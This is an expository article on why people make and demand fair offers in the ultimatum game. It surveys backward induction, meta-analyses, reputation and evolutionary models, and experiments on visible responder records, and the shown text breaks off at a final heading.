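# Reputation, Self-Image and the Larger Social Game as Explanations of Fair Offers in Bargaining

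## Why are fair offers a puzzle, and what is the larger game?

The ultimatum game is a bargaining experiment for two people. The proposer suggests how to split a sum of money provided by the experimenter. The responder either accepts the split or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. They play only one round and cannot haggle. Economists and psychologists have run the game and its variants thousands of times since 1982, because people do not play it as they would if they wanted only to get as much money as possible. Proposers commonly offer close to half, and responders turn down small offers even though this leaves them with nothing.

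Some explanations start from the fact that bargains outside the laboratory rarely stand alone. A person who accepts a bad deal may get more bad deals, and a person who offers one may lose partners, standing or some self-respect. On this view, the two-player game is part of a larger game that also includes the later dealings, audiences and self-judgments that the same choice affects. Researchers disagree about how much of the fairness in the laboratory comes from that larger game.

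### The prediction

Suppose the players can divide a sum of 10 only into whole units. The standard way to solve the game is backward induction, which starts with the last move, in this case the responder's. If the proposer has offered 3, she gets 3 by accepting and 0 by rejecting, so she accepts if she cares only about money. She accepts an offer of 2 or 1 for the same reason. At an offer of 0 she gets nothing either way, so she may accept or reject. The proposer can predict this, so he offers 1 and keeps 9, or offers 0 if he is sure that she will accept it.

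Game theorists call this kind of solution a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a set of strategies that remain best replies at every point the game could reach, including points it never does. Without that last condition, the theory predicts almost nothing. A plain Nash equilibrium requires only that neither player could gain by changing strategy while the other's strategy stays fixed. Suppose the responder has an acceptance threshold, the smallest offer she will accept, of 5. If the proposer offers 5, he keeps 5. If he offers 4, she refuses and he gets nothing. If he offers 6, he keeps only 4, so 5 is his best reply. A lower threshold would bring the responder the same 5 and a higher one would bring her nothing, so she cannot gain by changing her strategy either, and the equal split is a Nash equilibrium.

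The same argument works with 2 or 7 in place of 5. Güth and Kocher (2013) point out in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* that every possible division of the sum is an equilibrium outcome. In *Learning To Be Imperfect*, Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) set the sum at 40, exclude offers of zero, and count forty equilibria of this sort. Only one of them, with an offer of 1 and a threshold of 1, is subgame-perfect.

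Subgame perfection eliminates the other thirty-nine equilibria because they rest on empty threats. A responder with a threshold of 5 is in effect threatening to reject an offer of 4. She never has to carry out the threat as long as the proposer offers 5. But if an offer of 4 did arrive, rejecting it would cost her 4 and gain her nothing, and a proposer who knows this has no reason to believe her. Anyone who wants to explain fair offers by the responder's threat has to explain why she would refuse the money once it was offered.

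### What people do

Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first experiment in 1982. The project began in September 1977, when the organisers of a workshop for game theorists and social psychologists offered funds for experiments and Güth got 1,000 German marks. Falk lists the main results in a set of lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*. Twenty-one proposers each made an offer from a sum of a few marks. Seven offered exactly half, and the mean offer was 37%. A week later, when the players had experience of the game, the mean fell to 32% and only two proposers offered half. Responders rejected five of the 21 offers.

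So the proposers had moved a little towards the prediction, but many responders did not behave as predicted. Later data show a similar pattern. Cooper and Dutcher (2011), in *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games*, pooled data from seven papers in which people played repeatedly against different strangers. With experience, responders became more willing to accept high offers and less willing to accept low ones. This counts against the idea that people refuse small offers because they don't yet understand the game, since practice should then make them refuse less often.

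*Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003), the usual reference for typical figures, reviews 37 papers with 75 separate results from 25 countries. On average, proposers offered 40.4% of the sum, and responders rejected 16.2% of offers. Average offers varied widely between studies, with 26% in one study in Peru and 51% in one Japanese study.

The median sum in the review was only 10 dollars, but there is little evidence that proposers make fair offers because so little money is at stake. Going from the smallest sum in the review to the largest, measured against national income per head, lowers the share offered by less than six percentage points. Larney, Rotella and Barclay, in *Stake size effects in ultimatum game and dictator game offers*, combined 31 studies that varied the sum and found almost no effect on ultimatum offers. Responders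 reject less often when more money is at stake, but Oosterbeek and colleagues calculate that the sum has to grow by 48% to have the same effect on rejections as one extra percentage point in the share offered. One extra point adds only about 2.5% to the money in an average offer, so responders evidently respond much more to how their share compares with the proposer's than to the amount.

According to Güth and Kocher, responders almost always accept offers of 40 to 50% of the total, and accept less and less often as offers shrink. Below 20% the acceptance rate falls quickly towards zero, so an offer of 1 out of 10 is very likely to be rejected.

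With responders like these, a proposer who cares only about money has good reason to offer a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sum is 10 and responders always accept 5, accept 4 nine times in ten, and accept 2 three times in ten. An offer of 5 then earns the proposer 5 on average, an offer of 4 earns 5.4 (nine-tenths of 6), and an offer of 2 earns 2.4 (three-tenths of 8). Similarly, at real rejection rates, proposers earn the most by offering either an equal split or about 40%. Much of the generosity could therefore be prudence. The refusals that make it prudent are harder to explain. A refusal destroys the whole sum, so it cannot come from a wish to increase the players' combined payoff, which is one possible explanation for cooperation in other experimental games.

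### Taking away the right to refuse

The dictator game is the ultimatum game without the responder's right to reject, so the responder can't threaten to refuse a low offer. If the proposer wants only money, the game has a single equilibrium, in which he gives 0. People who make fair offers purely out of fairness should give as much in this game as in the ultimatum game, while people who make them purely out of fear of rejection should give nothing.

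In *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994) ran the ultimatum and dictator games for real money and found significantly higher offers in the ultimatum game. They concluded that fairness alone cannot explain what proposers do. Doubling the sum did not change the result. *Social preferences across different populations*, a meta-analysis by Cochard and colleagues that covers many more experiments, found a mean offer of 41.5% across 96 ultimatum results and 25.3% across 144 dictator results.

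The gap of about 16 points roughly measures how much fear of rejection adds to offers. Fear of rejection cannot explain the remaining quarter of the sum, which goes to a stranger who cannot reject it.

The gap between the two averages is only a rough measure of the part that fear of rejection plays, because each average combines different kinds of people. A proposer who would freely give 2 but expects the responder to reject anything less than 4 will offer 4, and half of that is a precaution. Another who would freely give 5 and expects the same threshold will offer 5, and none of it is a precaution. The gap also varies from place to place. Cochard and colleagues estimate it at nearly 18 points for the most economically developed country in their data and 6 points for the least developed, where they could not distinguish it statistically from zero. Fear of rejection may well play a large part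 among American students and a small one elsewhere.

### The bargain inside the larger game

Neither the refusals nor the dictators' gifts make sense if only the money from the immediate bargain counts. The embedding argument is that players, or at least their habits, are adapted to situations where more than that money is at stake. Gale and colleagues observe that people rarely play pure take-it-or-leave-it games in everyday life and seldom bargain in total anonymity. Refusing a positive offer can therefore maintain a reputation for toughness. It can also make sense when there are other sellers, since a shopper who turns down an acceptable price in one store may be planning to look for a better one in the next.

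This explanation keeps the logic of backward induction but applies it to the larger game. The refusal looked irrational because it was treated as the last move. If others hear about it and bargain with the same responder later, she may recover the money she gives up today through better offers. Similarly, proposers who make low offers may put off partners they will want later.

It helps to write the whole payoff of a choice as a sum of four parts:

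U = M + F + S + I

- M is money now. In the ultimatum game this already includes fear of rejection, since a low offer earns the proposer nothing if the responder refuses it.
- F is the effect of the choice on the value of later offers. For a responder this runs through her reputation for toughness, which is what later proposers know or believe about the low offers she has refused. For a proposer it runs through his reputation for fairness, which is what later partners know or believe about the offers he has made.
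- S is social image, or what others think of the player, which he or she values even when it brings no later gain.
- I is self-image, or what the choice tells the player about what kind of person he or she is.

The standard prediction is the special case in which F, S and I are all zero. The sum is an illustration to help organise the evidence, and it does not imply that people add up four numbers before they choose. The parts may not be independent, since being watched could change how a person judges himself as well as how others judge him.

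F and S are easy to confuse because both require somebody to find out about the choice. They differ when the observer is a stranger who will never deal with the player again and will tell nobody. F is then zero, but S may not be, because the player may still care what the stranger thinks. Unlike F and S, self-image does not require an observer.

In an example with made-up values, a proposer divides 10 units with another player who cannot refuse, so fear of rejection does not affect the offer. The proposer loses 0.4 in self-image for each unit his offer falls short of 5. If others see the offer, he also loses 0.5 in later dealings and 0.8 in social image for each missing unit.

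| | Offers 5, seen | Offers 0, seen | Offers 5, unseen | Offers 0, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money now (M) | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Later offers (F) | 0 | −2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Social image (S) | 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-image (I) | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Total (U) | 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 8 |

When others are watching, each unit he gives away costs him 1 in money but reduces his losses from the other three terms by 1.7, so he gives 5. He stops there because giving more would not reduce those losses any further. In private, each unit still costs him 1 but reduces those losses by only 0.4, so he keeps everything.

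An experimenter who saw only the two offers, 5 in public and 0 in private, could wrongly conclude that this man does not care about his self-image. He does, but his self-image loss from offering nothing is only 2, in private as in public, which is too little on its own to outweigh 5 in money. The experimenter also could not tell from the offers whether he was worried about future partners or about the opinion of the people in the room. If the only witnesses were strangers he would never meet again, F would be zero, but each unit he gave would still spare him a loss of 1.2, so he would still offer 5.

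A fourth idea, besides reputation, social image and self-image, is that the player may be applying a rule learned elsewhere without weighing consequences at all. Gale and colleagues picture a person who plays too many games to give each one full attention. The labels and setting of a new game trigger the norm that has served this person in similar-looking situations. They borrow the economist Robert Frank's example of diners who leave tips in restaurants they will never visit again. On this account, the larger game explains where the rule came from, but the player need not think about that game when choosing. If the audience disappears, the proposer in the table drops to 0 at once, while a rule-follower keeps offering 5, at least until he learns otherwise from experience.

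### Can the argument fail a test?

An obvious objection is that a sum like this can fit any behaviour. If a responder refuses 2, we can say her self-respect was worth 3 to her, and if she accepts, that it was worth only 1. Neither claim could turn out false, because the only evidence for the value is the choice it is supposed to explain. Güth and Kocher write that the results refute the narrow assumption that people always maximise their own payoff, but that rationality in a broader sense may well survive once one allows for aversions, intrinsic motives, concern for others and emotions. That seems right, but it also supports the objection, because a theory that can allow for so many factors is very hard to refute.

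The objection is sound against anyone who fills in the values afterwards. It is much weaker when an experimenter removes one term while keeping the others, and predicts in advance which way offers will move. A one-shot game, in which two people meet once and nobody passes on what they did, removes later offers. A double-blind design removes social image, because neither the other player nor the experimenter can link a choice to a person. Self-image is harder to remove, since players know what they chose, but an experimenter can weaken it, for instance by letting them avoid finding out how their choice affects the other person. If offers stay the same when a term is removed, that term was not what kept them high.

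When Cochard and colleagues assembled their ultimatum results, they excluded every experiment in which the same two people played each other repeatedly, to keep reputation out, and the mean offer was still 41.5%. A straightforward calculation about future partners therefore cannot fully explain laboratory offers. Anyone defending that explanation has to add that players do not quite believe in the anonymity, or that they are following rules from settings where reputation does count, and each of these claims needs its own test.

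Fair offers that remain after later offers and social image have been removed are not necessarily due to self-image. The main rival explanation, that people simply prefer equal outcomes, also predicts that some would remain. To support the self-image explanation, researchers have to show that offers change when self-image changes. They also have to establish beforehand what the players would consider a fair offer, because it is not always half. In experiments by Güth and Reinhard Tietz, players bid for their roles at auction. The proposer's role sold for about twice as much as the responder's, and hardly anyone split the sum equally. The responder's share was around a third.

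Learned rules are the hardest explanation to distinguish from a preference for equality. A person who offers 5 out of habit and a person who offers 5 because she likes equality will both keep offering 5 when the experimenter removes the audience. To tell them apart, researchers have to look at whether offers change with practice, or differ between people who learned their rules in different places.

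## How can a reputation for refusing low offers make fair offers pay?

A simple case shows when a reputation for toughness is worth its cost. Suppose a responder bargains repeatedly, each time with a different proposer, and is normally offered h. In one round, a proposer offers her a smaller amount, l. If she accepts, later proposers find out with probability w, and if they do, they all offer her l from then on. If she refuses, she gets nothing in this round but keeps receiving h afterward. Money in the next round is worth only a fraction d as much to her as money now, either because she is impatient or because there may not be a next round.

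If word gets round, she loses h − l in every later round, which comes to d(h − l)/(1 − d) in today's money. Refusing costs her l for certain. She therefore does better to refuse whenever

w × d(h − l)/(1 − d) > l

If the sum is 10, with h = 5, l = 2 and d = 0.9, the later losses come to 0.9 × 3/0.1 = 27. Refusing then pays if 27w is more than 2, so w must be above about 0.074. A one-in-thirteen chance that later proposers hear about the response is enough.

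The answer changes a lot with the size of the low offer and with how much the future counts:

| Low offer (out of 10) | Break-even w if d = 0.9 | Break-even w if d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.17 | refusing never pays |
| 4 | 0.44 | refusing never pays |

Concern for reputation justifies refusing a very small offer far more easily than refusing one just short of half. Responders in laboratory experiments also refuse very small offers more often than nearly equal ones, but a dislike of unequal shares would produce the same pattern.

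The responder in this example starts with a reputation for refusing low offers. A responder whom proposers already regard as soft has to build that reputation, and a single refusal may not convince them. Suppose everyone hears about her refusals, but proposers switch from offering 2 to offering 5 only after she has refused k times in a row. She gives up 2 in each of those rounds and gets 5 in every round afterwards, which is worth it if d^k × h is greater than l. At d = 0.9, refusing is worthwhile if proposers need eight refusals to switch, but not if they need nine.

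### When everyone knows which round is the last

This arithmetic assumes that another bargain may always follow. Suppose instead that everyone knows there will be exactly 100 bargains. In the hundredth, the responder has no later offers to protect, so she would accept 2, and the proposer, knowing this, offers 2. In the ninety-ninth, the responder knows the next offer will be 2 even if she refuses, so she accepts 2 there as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

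The economist Reinhard Selten found this problem in a story about a chain store. The store faces one possible competitor after another and can start a ruinous price war against any that enters its markets. Entering a market is like making a low offer, and fighting is like refusing one at one's own expense. Intuitively, the store should fight early entrants to scare off the rest, but backward induction implies that it never fights. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out that by this reasoning, even if the store had fought every previous entrant, the next one would still confidently expect it to give in.

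They trace the result to the assumption that everybody is certain that giving in is the store's best reply, and that everybody knows that everybody is certain. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) also shows that a little doubt is enough to change the outcome. In the ultimatum game, there would be a small probability that the responder is a tough type who would rather have nothing than accept 2. An ordinary responder then has a reason to imitate the tough type, because the first time she accepts 2 she reveals that she isn't tough, and every later proposer will offer her 2.

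Kreps and Wilson's solution also applies when the proposer chooses between offering 5 and 2 out of 10. If he offers 2 instead of 5, he gains 3 if the responder accepts and loses 5 if she refuses. He therefore expects to gain from the low offer only if he thinks the chance of a refusal is below 3/8. In the last round, only a tough responder refuses the low offer, so he offers 5 only if he thinks the chance that she is tough is above 3/8.

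With two rounds left, an ordinary responder sometimes bluffs by refusing a low offer, just often enough that a refusal raises the next proposer's estimate of the probability that she is tough to 3/8. If the estimate was p before, the total chance of a refusal is p divided by 3/8. This exceeds 3/8, and so deters a low offer, if p is above (3/8)². Each additional round multiplies the required probability by another 3/8, so with n rounds left, a low offer is deterred if p is above (3/8)ⁿ.

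These numbers shrink quickly. Suppose proposers initially believe there is a 1% chance that the responder is tough. Since (3/8)⁵ is about 0.7% and (3/8)⁴ about 2%, the first 96 of 100 proposers offer 5, and the first low offer comes with four rounds to go. If they initially put the chance at one in a million, low offers begin with 14 rounds to go. For a given initial belief, low offers begin the same number of rounds from the end, however long the series is.

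The doubt can take more than one form. Kreps and Wilson imagine a store that enjoys fighting. Milgrom and Roberts assume that fighting is always costly in the short run, but that there is a small chance the store follows a simple rule and repeats whatever it did before. The four economists together study the same problem of a known last round in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982), using another standard game in which each of two players is tempted to cheat the other.

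All these versions require people to think it possible that somebody refuses low offers for reasons other than later gain. Reputation can greatly magnify the effect of a few such people, or even of a rumour that they exist, but it can't entirely replace them. The theory also predicts that refusals will be rare before the last few rounds, because proposers rarely risk a low offer. Yet laboratory responders also refuse low offers in games with no later rounds, where ordinary responders would accept them if their concern for reputation were fully calculating.

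An endless series of bargains avoids the problem of a last round and makes fair offers possible, but it doesn't explain why people would settle on them. Milgrom and Roberts show that with no final competitor, a credible threat to fight is easy to construct, but so are many other equilibria. In the opening example, people could just as well expect every responder to accept 2 and treat a refusal as an oddity that tells them nothing about the responder's next decision.

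### Letting the strategies compete

One way to choose among the possibilities is to assume that successful behaviour spreads through a population, rather than that players calculate their best move. Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000) do this in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, where players divide a sum of 1. Each player has an offer p, which he makes as proposer, and a threshold q, the smallest offer he accepts as responder. Everyone is equally likely to play either role. The population changes by replicator dynamics, in which strategies that earn more than average become more common, whether through imitation or inheritance.

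They begin with a game that allows only two offers, a high one h and a low one l, both below half. Three strategies matter:

- The low strategy offers l and accepts anything.
- The lenient strategy offers h and accepts anything.
- The fair strategy offers h and refuses l.

A fourth strategy, which offers l but refuses l, never earns more than the low strategy and dies out. The table gives each strategy's earnings from two games against the same opponent, one as proposer and one as responder, for h = 0.4 and l = 0.2. The first figure in each cell applies when proposers know nothing about responders. The second applies when proposers who would normally offer h cut their average offer by 0.1 to responders who would accept l.

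| | Against low | Against lenient | Against fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 / 1 | 1.2 / 1.1 | 0.4 / 0.3 |
| Lenient | 0.8 / 0.9 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0.9 |
| Fair | 0.6 / 0.7 | 1 / 1.1 | 1 / 1 |

Without information, the fair strategy can beat the low strategy but tends to lose share to the lenient one. In a population of only low and fair players, the low strategy wins if it starts with a share above 1 − h, or 60%, and otherwise the fair strategy wins. When everyone offers h, as fair and lenient players do, acceptance thresholds make no difference, so the two types earn the same and their numbers drift at random. But when a few low players occasionally appear, lenient players accept their offers of 0.2 and fair players refuse them, so lenient players earn more and their share grows.

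A low offer leaves the proposer 0.8 if the responder accepts, while a high offer leaves him 0.6 for certain, so he eventually does better with the low offer, once more than three-quarters of responders are lenient. In general, the threshold is (1 − h)/(1 − l). From then on, the low strategy spreads until it has replaced the other two. The model ends up at the subgame-perfect equilibrium even though no one in it reasons about anything.

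Suppose proposers sometimes learn that a responder would accept l, and offer less as a result. Let a be the average cut in the offer from someone who would otherwise give h. Lenient players now receive less than fair ones even when everyone normally offers h, so they no longer accumulate, and the fair strategy becomes stable. The low strategy also needs a larger share of the population to beat the fair one: more than 1 − h + a, up from 1 − h. With h = 0.4 and a = 0.1, this threshold rises from 60% to 70%. The higher threshold helps a little, but stopping the drift towards leniency matters far more, because the fair strategy already had the better starting position without information.

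Nowak and colleagues emphasise that even a very small a has this effect, but the payoffs imply that it also depends on how common low players are. A fair player's payoff exceeds a lenient player's by a when the proposer is inclined to offer h, and falls short by l when the proposer is inclined to offer l. Fair players therefore earn more on average only while the share of low players is below a/(a + l). With l = 0.2, this threshold is one-third for a = 0.1 but under 5% for a = 0.01. When a is very small, reputation can therefore protect a fair population only if low offers are rare.

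Nowak and colleagues simulate the full model, which allows any offer p and any acceptance threshold q. In each generation, 100 players play about 50 rounds in each role against random partners. They leave offspring in proportion to their earnings, and the offspring copy their parents' p and q with an error of at most 0.005. A fraction w of the population hears about each accepted offer. A proposer offers his own p or the smallest amount he knows the responder has accepted, whichever is less. One time in ten, he tries an offer up to 0.1 below his own p, which gives him a chance of finding responders who will accept less.

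With w = 0, offers and thresholds both fall almost to zero. As w rises, they approach one-half, with thresholds slightly below offers. More rounds per generation also move both toward one-half. The same two players need never meet twice. News of refusals does not circulate in this simulation, so a refusal only keeps a low figure off the responder's record.

De Silva and Sigmund (2010), in *Public Good Games with Incentives*, describe how offers and thresholds change in a similar population of 1,000 players who start with random strategies. Whether or not players are anonymous, the average offer first drops, then recovers until offers and thresholds are about equal. Both then fall slowly towards zero if players are anonymous, but rise slowly to a little under half if proposers know what a responder has accepted before.

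### How does anyone find out who is lenient?

There is a gap in the two-offer model. If every proposer offers h, no responder ever has a chance to accept l, and nobody can learn which of them would. De Silva and Sigmund fill it with mistakes. Suppose that with probability ε a proposer who means to offer h offers l by accident, that everyone hears how the responder reacted, and that another round follows with probability d. Being lenient is then a disadvantage if

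l < d(1 − ε)h

This is nearly the same as the condition at the start of the section, which simplifies to l < dh if later proposers are certain to hear about an acceptance (w = 1). The mistakes make it only slightly stricter. With offers of 5 and 2, d = 0.9 and one mistake in twenty, the right-hand side is about 4.3, well above the low offer of 2.

They also suggest that people learn about each other outside the bargain, such as by watching how someone reacts to noisy children or the daily news. Someone who feels cheated often complains to a large audience. They consider this sensible, because a person who refuses an offer can recover the money given up only if others hear about the refusal.

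In the same analysis, De Silva and Sigmund compare punishment with reward. In the two-offer game, offering h instead of l amounts to a gift of h − l, and refusing l amounts to fining the proposer. With h = 0.4 and l = 0.2, refusing l costs the responder 0.2 and the proposer 0.8. In the game they compare it with, the first player may give the second some money, which the experimenter multiplies. The second player may then return part of it as a reward.

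When players have a small chance of learning who punishes, there are two stable outcomes, one of them fair. If they instead have a small chance of learning who rewards, no outcome is stable, and the population stays with one strategy for a long time before suddenly switching to another. Generosity is secure in the reward game only if recipients who return nothing are very likely to become known for it. Mistakes also help less in the reward game. People who mean to give sometimes fail to, which shows how others react to a missing gift, but someone who means to keep his money is unlikely to give it away by accident.

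### What stops the share at half?

Nowak and colleagues allow only strategies in which p + q is at most 1, so that no player demands more as responder than he would keep as proposer. They call this restriction reasonable, and the equal split depends on it.

If a proposer knows exactly what a responder will accept, his best offer is that amount, provided it leaves him something. Responders who demand more therefore get more, and thresholds rise. Nowak and colleagues report that, without the restriction, proposers in a population with full information end up handing over almost the entire sum. The restriction stops this rise because the offer p and the threshold q together cannot exceed 1. Once offers have risen to match thresholds, p equals q, so neither can exceed one-half.

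The two-offer game has the same weakness. There, the larger range of starting points leads to the fair strategy whenever h is below 1/2 + a. With full information, a equals h − l, so the condition reduces to l being less than 1/2, whatever the value of h. A "high" offer of 0.9 would therefore qualify as easily as one of 0.4. Partial information might stop the climb earlier, but there is no obvious reason for it to stop at exactly half. The model thus explains quite well why offers rise above the minimum, but much of its explanation for why they end up equal is built into its assumptions.

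de Jong, Uyttendaele and Tuyls (2014), in *Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game*, raise a different objection. If everyone plays both roles equally often, any split that the whole population agrees on gives each player half the sum on average. In the table above, low players among themselves earn 1, exactly as fair players do. Reputation may help people to work out what to offer one another, but a preference for high offers does not follow directly from it.

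The objection is correct about populations, but it doesn't refute the model, which relies on differences between individuals. A lenient player surrounded by people who offer h gets worse offers than her fair neighbours, which is enough to keep leniency rare. Still, players gain nothing on average when a fair convention replaces a low one, so anyone who thinks that fair offers spread because fair groups prosper has to identify some other benefit, such as fewer refused bargains along the way.

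De Jong and colleagues also simulated networks of 10 to 10,000 learning agents and found that adding reputation made no significant difference. This is weak evidence against Nowak and colleagues, because the agents used reputation to choose partners, not to decide what to offer. Most agents also knew little about the partners available to them. Even with 50 agents, only about a quarter of the reports an agent received concerned one of its own neighbours.

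### When information costs something

In the evolutionary models so far, proposers learn about responders for free, but in Berger and De Silva's (2021) *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information*, they must pay to do so. The paper studies a general game in which a challenger decides whether to attack and a defender decides whether to retaliate. The two-offer ultimatum game and the chain store's problem are special cases. In the ultimatum version, a proposer's three sensible options are to offer h to everyone, to offer l to everyone, or to pay a fee to check the responder's record and offer l only if the record suggests she will accept it.

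Even a small fee for checking a responder's reputation can undermine fair offers. If all responders are tough, proposers learn nothing new by checking, so they stop paying the fee. But if they neither check nor make low offers, soft responders earn as much as tough ones and can multiply by chance until low offers become profitable again. Berger and De Silva prove that only one state is evolutionarily stable, meaning that a few newcomers with another strategy cannot upset it. In that state, proposers make low offers and responders accept them.

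Fair offers can nevertheless last a long time. In Berger and De Silva's model, people occasionally switch to whatever strategy works best against the current population, and the result depends on how much a proposer learns when he pays to check a responder's past. If he sees only the responder's most recent reaction to a low offer, and checking is cheap, most starting points lead to a population in which proposers make fair offers without checking and most responders are prepared to refuse low ones. Proposers who check eventually die out, but by then they have made it profitable for responders to be willing to refuse low offers.

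A long record has the opposite effect, because it lets responders refuse low offers less often. If the possible offers are 5 and 2 out of 10, a proposer who expects an offer of 2 to be refused slightly more than three-eighths of the time prefers to offer 5. A responder with a long and visible record does not need to refuse more often than that. Once all responders refuse at about this rate, their records look alike, so proposers gain nothing by checking them and stop. Soft responders then do better than tough ones, and proposers go back to making low offers.

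Simulations with 10,000 agents, who make mistakes and copy their richer friends, give much the same result. The agents play a version of the game in which a passer-by can respect an owner's property or take it. In one run, where passers-by could see only an owner's last reaction, about 70% of them came to respect property without checking and about 20% checked first. In another, where they could see the last 35 reactions, respect for property broke down completely.

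This seems to contradict Nowak and colleagues, who found that more information leads to fairer offers, but the two models give responders different choices. Nowak and colleagues' responders have a fixed threshold q, so they cannot refuse an offer of 2 on some days and accept it on others, and more information can only make their type clearer. Berger and De Silva's responders can respond differently to the same offer, and their proposers have to decide whether a record is worth the fee. These assumptions seem closer to most real dealings, although Berger and De Silva expect the fee to be small where people gossip. Gossip also often covers only the latest incident, which is the kind of information that supports fair offers in their model.

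### The same two people, again and again

Many real bargains are between people who know each other, such as an employer and a worker who negotiate wages every year. Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty (2026), in *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game*, model such pairs. In each round the proposer offers either half the sum or a small amount near zero, and the responder demands one or the other. Each can react to what the other did in the previous round. A fair responder always demands half. A complying proposer or responder starts with half and then matches whatever the other player last demanded or offered.

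Two complying players will split the sum equally in every round. But a stubborn proposer can exploit a complying responder by always offering l. He gets nothing in the first round, when she demands half, and 1 − l in every later round, because by then she has given in. His average per round is d(1 − l), where d is the chance of another round, while a proposer who offers half gets 1 − h. Stubbornness therefore pays if d is greater than (1 − h)/(1 − l). This fraction is the same as before because the proposer again weighs a sure 1 − h against a chance of 1 − l. With h = 0.5 and l = 0.05, it is about 0.53, which corresponds to an average game of only 2.1 rounds.

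In shorter games, a population of complying proposers and complying responders can resist newcomers who always make and accept low offers. In longer games it can't, although a population of complying proposers and fair responders still resists them. Stubborn proposers matched with complying responders can outcompete even that population. When Mandal and colleagues simulated evolution over many generations, with mutations and reasonably strong selection, fair play became less common as the games became longer. In large populations, it dropped abruptly near the critical value of d.

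This reverses the usual finding for the repeated prisoners' dilemma, where long relationships help cooperation. It also seems to reverse the opening example, where a higher d made refusing more worthwhile, but the responder in that example holds out for as long as necessary, whereas the complying responder gives in after one refusal. A proposer who expects the responder to give in benefits from a long future as much as a responder who will keep refusing does. The model probably makes compliance look worse than it would be in an ordinary ultimatum game, where the responder sees the offer before replying. In the model, both players move at the same time, so a complying responder has to settle in advance on accepting a low offer.

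A proposer who deals repeatedly with one responder may also have a reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson analyse this case in a second model, in which a single competitor can enter repeatedly and neither side is sure how tough the other is. In the ultimatum game, the proposer would want the responder to believe that he will never offer more than 2, while she would want him to believe that she will never accept so little. Each may then hold out, hoping the other gives in first, even if it is virtually certain from the start that both will lose money in the meantime.

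## What happens when proposers can see a responder's past decisions?

If responders refuse low offers partly to protect a reputation for toughness, they should demand more when later proposers can find out what they have refused. In *The nature of human altruism*, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) report an experiment that tests this prediction. Participants played ten ultimatum games in each of two conditions, with 10 monetary units to divide in each game and real money at stake. Proposers met a new responder every game, so no pair could develop a relationship. In the reputation condition, the proposer could see how the current responder had treated earlier offers. In the baseline condition, the proposer knew nothing about the responder's past decisions.

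In every game, responders stated the lowest offer they would accept before seeing the proposer's offer, and the deal went through if the offer reached that threshold. Thresholds are more informative than a series of acceptances and refusals, because knowing that a responder accepted 5 doesn't tell us whether they would have accepted 2.

Responders who began in the baseline condition had an average threshold of about 3. When they entered the reputation condition in the eleventh game, the average immediately jumped to more than 4, before anyone could have learned from experience that a higher threshold is more profitable. Other participants played the two conditions in the opposite order, and their thresholds dropped as soon as the records disappeared. Cooper and Dutcher found that responders tend to become less willing to accept low offers with practice, so practice could explain the first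 group's rise but not the second group's fall.

Of the 94 responders, 82% had a higher average threshold when proposers could see their record, so a few extreme players do not account for the averages. Fehr and Henrich, who describe the same experiment, add that no responder lowered her threshold by a statistically significant amount. Proposers had to raise their offers to meet the higher thresholds, as the reputation argument predicts.

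In a series of ten games, refusing a low offer pays only if the responder does it early enough. Suppose proposers offer 3 to a responder who has never refused that amount, and 4 to one who has refused it once. A single refusal costs her 3 and brings her 1 more in each remaining game. If she refuses in the first game, she gives up 3 to gain 9. Refusing still pays in the sixth game, when she gains 4, but she breaks even in the seventh and loses money after that.

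### How much of the threshold is due to reputation?

A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer in the tenth game of the reputation condition and in all ten games of the baseline condition. But responders' average demand in the baseline, where nobody could see their record, was about 3, so reputation accounts for only a quarter or slightly more of the demand in the reputation condition.

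Fehr and Fischbacher attribute the remainder to strong reciprocity, a readiness to reward fair treatment and punish unfair treatment at one's own expense, with no later gain expected. Others think it is a habit from everyday dealings, where people do hear how others have behaved. The experiment can't settle that dispute, but it does rule out the simple explanation that responders refuse offers in the baseline because they don't understand when a reputation is worth having. They evidently do understand, because they adjust their demands as soon as the records appear or disappear.

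The additional unit may not be purely strategic either, since responders whose record is visible may also care how others see them. Social image is probably a small part of the effect because participants never learned one another's identities, but the experiment cannot separate it from the hope of better offers.

A participant who plays both conditions may also notice what the experimenter has changed and guess that her behaviour should change too. Tham (2021) and two co-authors avoided this problem by assigning each of 199 participants, recruited online in Japan, to a single condition. They used a mini-ultimatum game, in which the proposer can choose between only two offers, in this case splitting 1,000 coins equally or keeping 800 and offering 200. Participants believed that they were playing ten rounds with the same human proposer, but the proposer was a computer program that made the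 unequal offer in either eight rounds or all ten.

Some participants learned from the instructions that the proposer would decide afresh in every round, and the others that he had fixed all ten decisions at the start. A refusal wiped out his earnings for the round in both cases, but it could change what he offered next only in the first. Participants refused unequal offers significantly more often when they thought they could influence later ones. For any given participant, the estimated odds of a refusal were about eleven times higher. The effect on the whole group was smaller because participants differed so much in how readily they refused. Against a proposer who never made an equal offer, the group's refusal rate works out at roughly 70% instead of 50%.

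The effect therefore does not depend on people playing both conditions. The 50% figure also supports the view that much refusal has another source, since those refusals could not change any later offer. Participants' stated motives are consistent with this. On a five-point scale, those who could influence the proposer put 0.88 points more weight on discouraging further unfair offers. Participants put almost the same weight in both conditions on retaliation and on keeping the proposer from earning more than they did.

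The experiment has two limitations as a test of reputation. Participants received 100 yen for taking part and at most 15 yen more, depending on their coins, so refusing cost them very little. And the program never conceded in response to a refusal, so the experiment shows how responders try to influence a proposer, but not whether they succeed. Behaviour also changed in the last round, when there was no later offer to influence, and the researchers excluded that round from their main analysis.

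### When does a public record make no difference?

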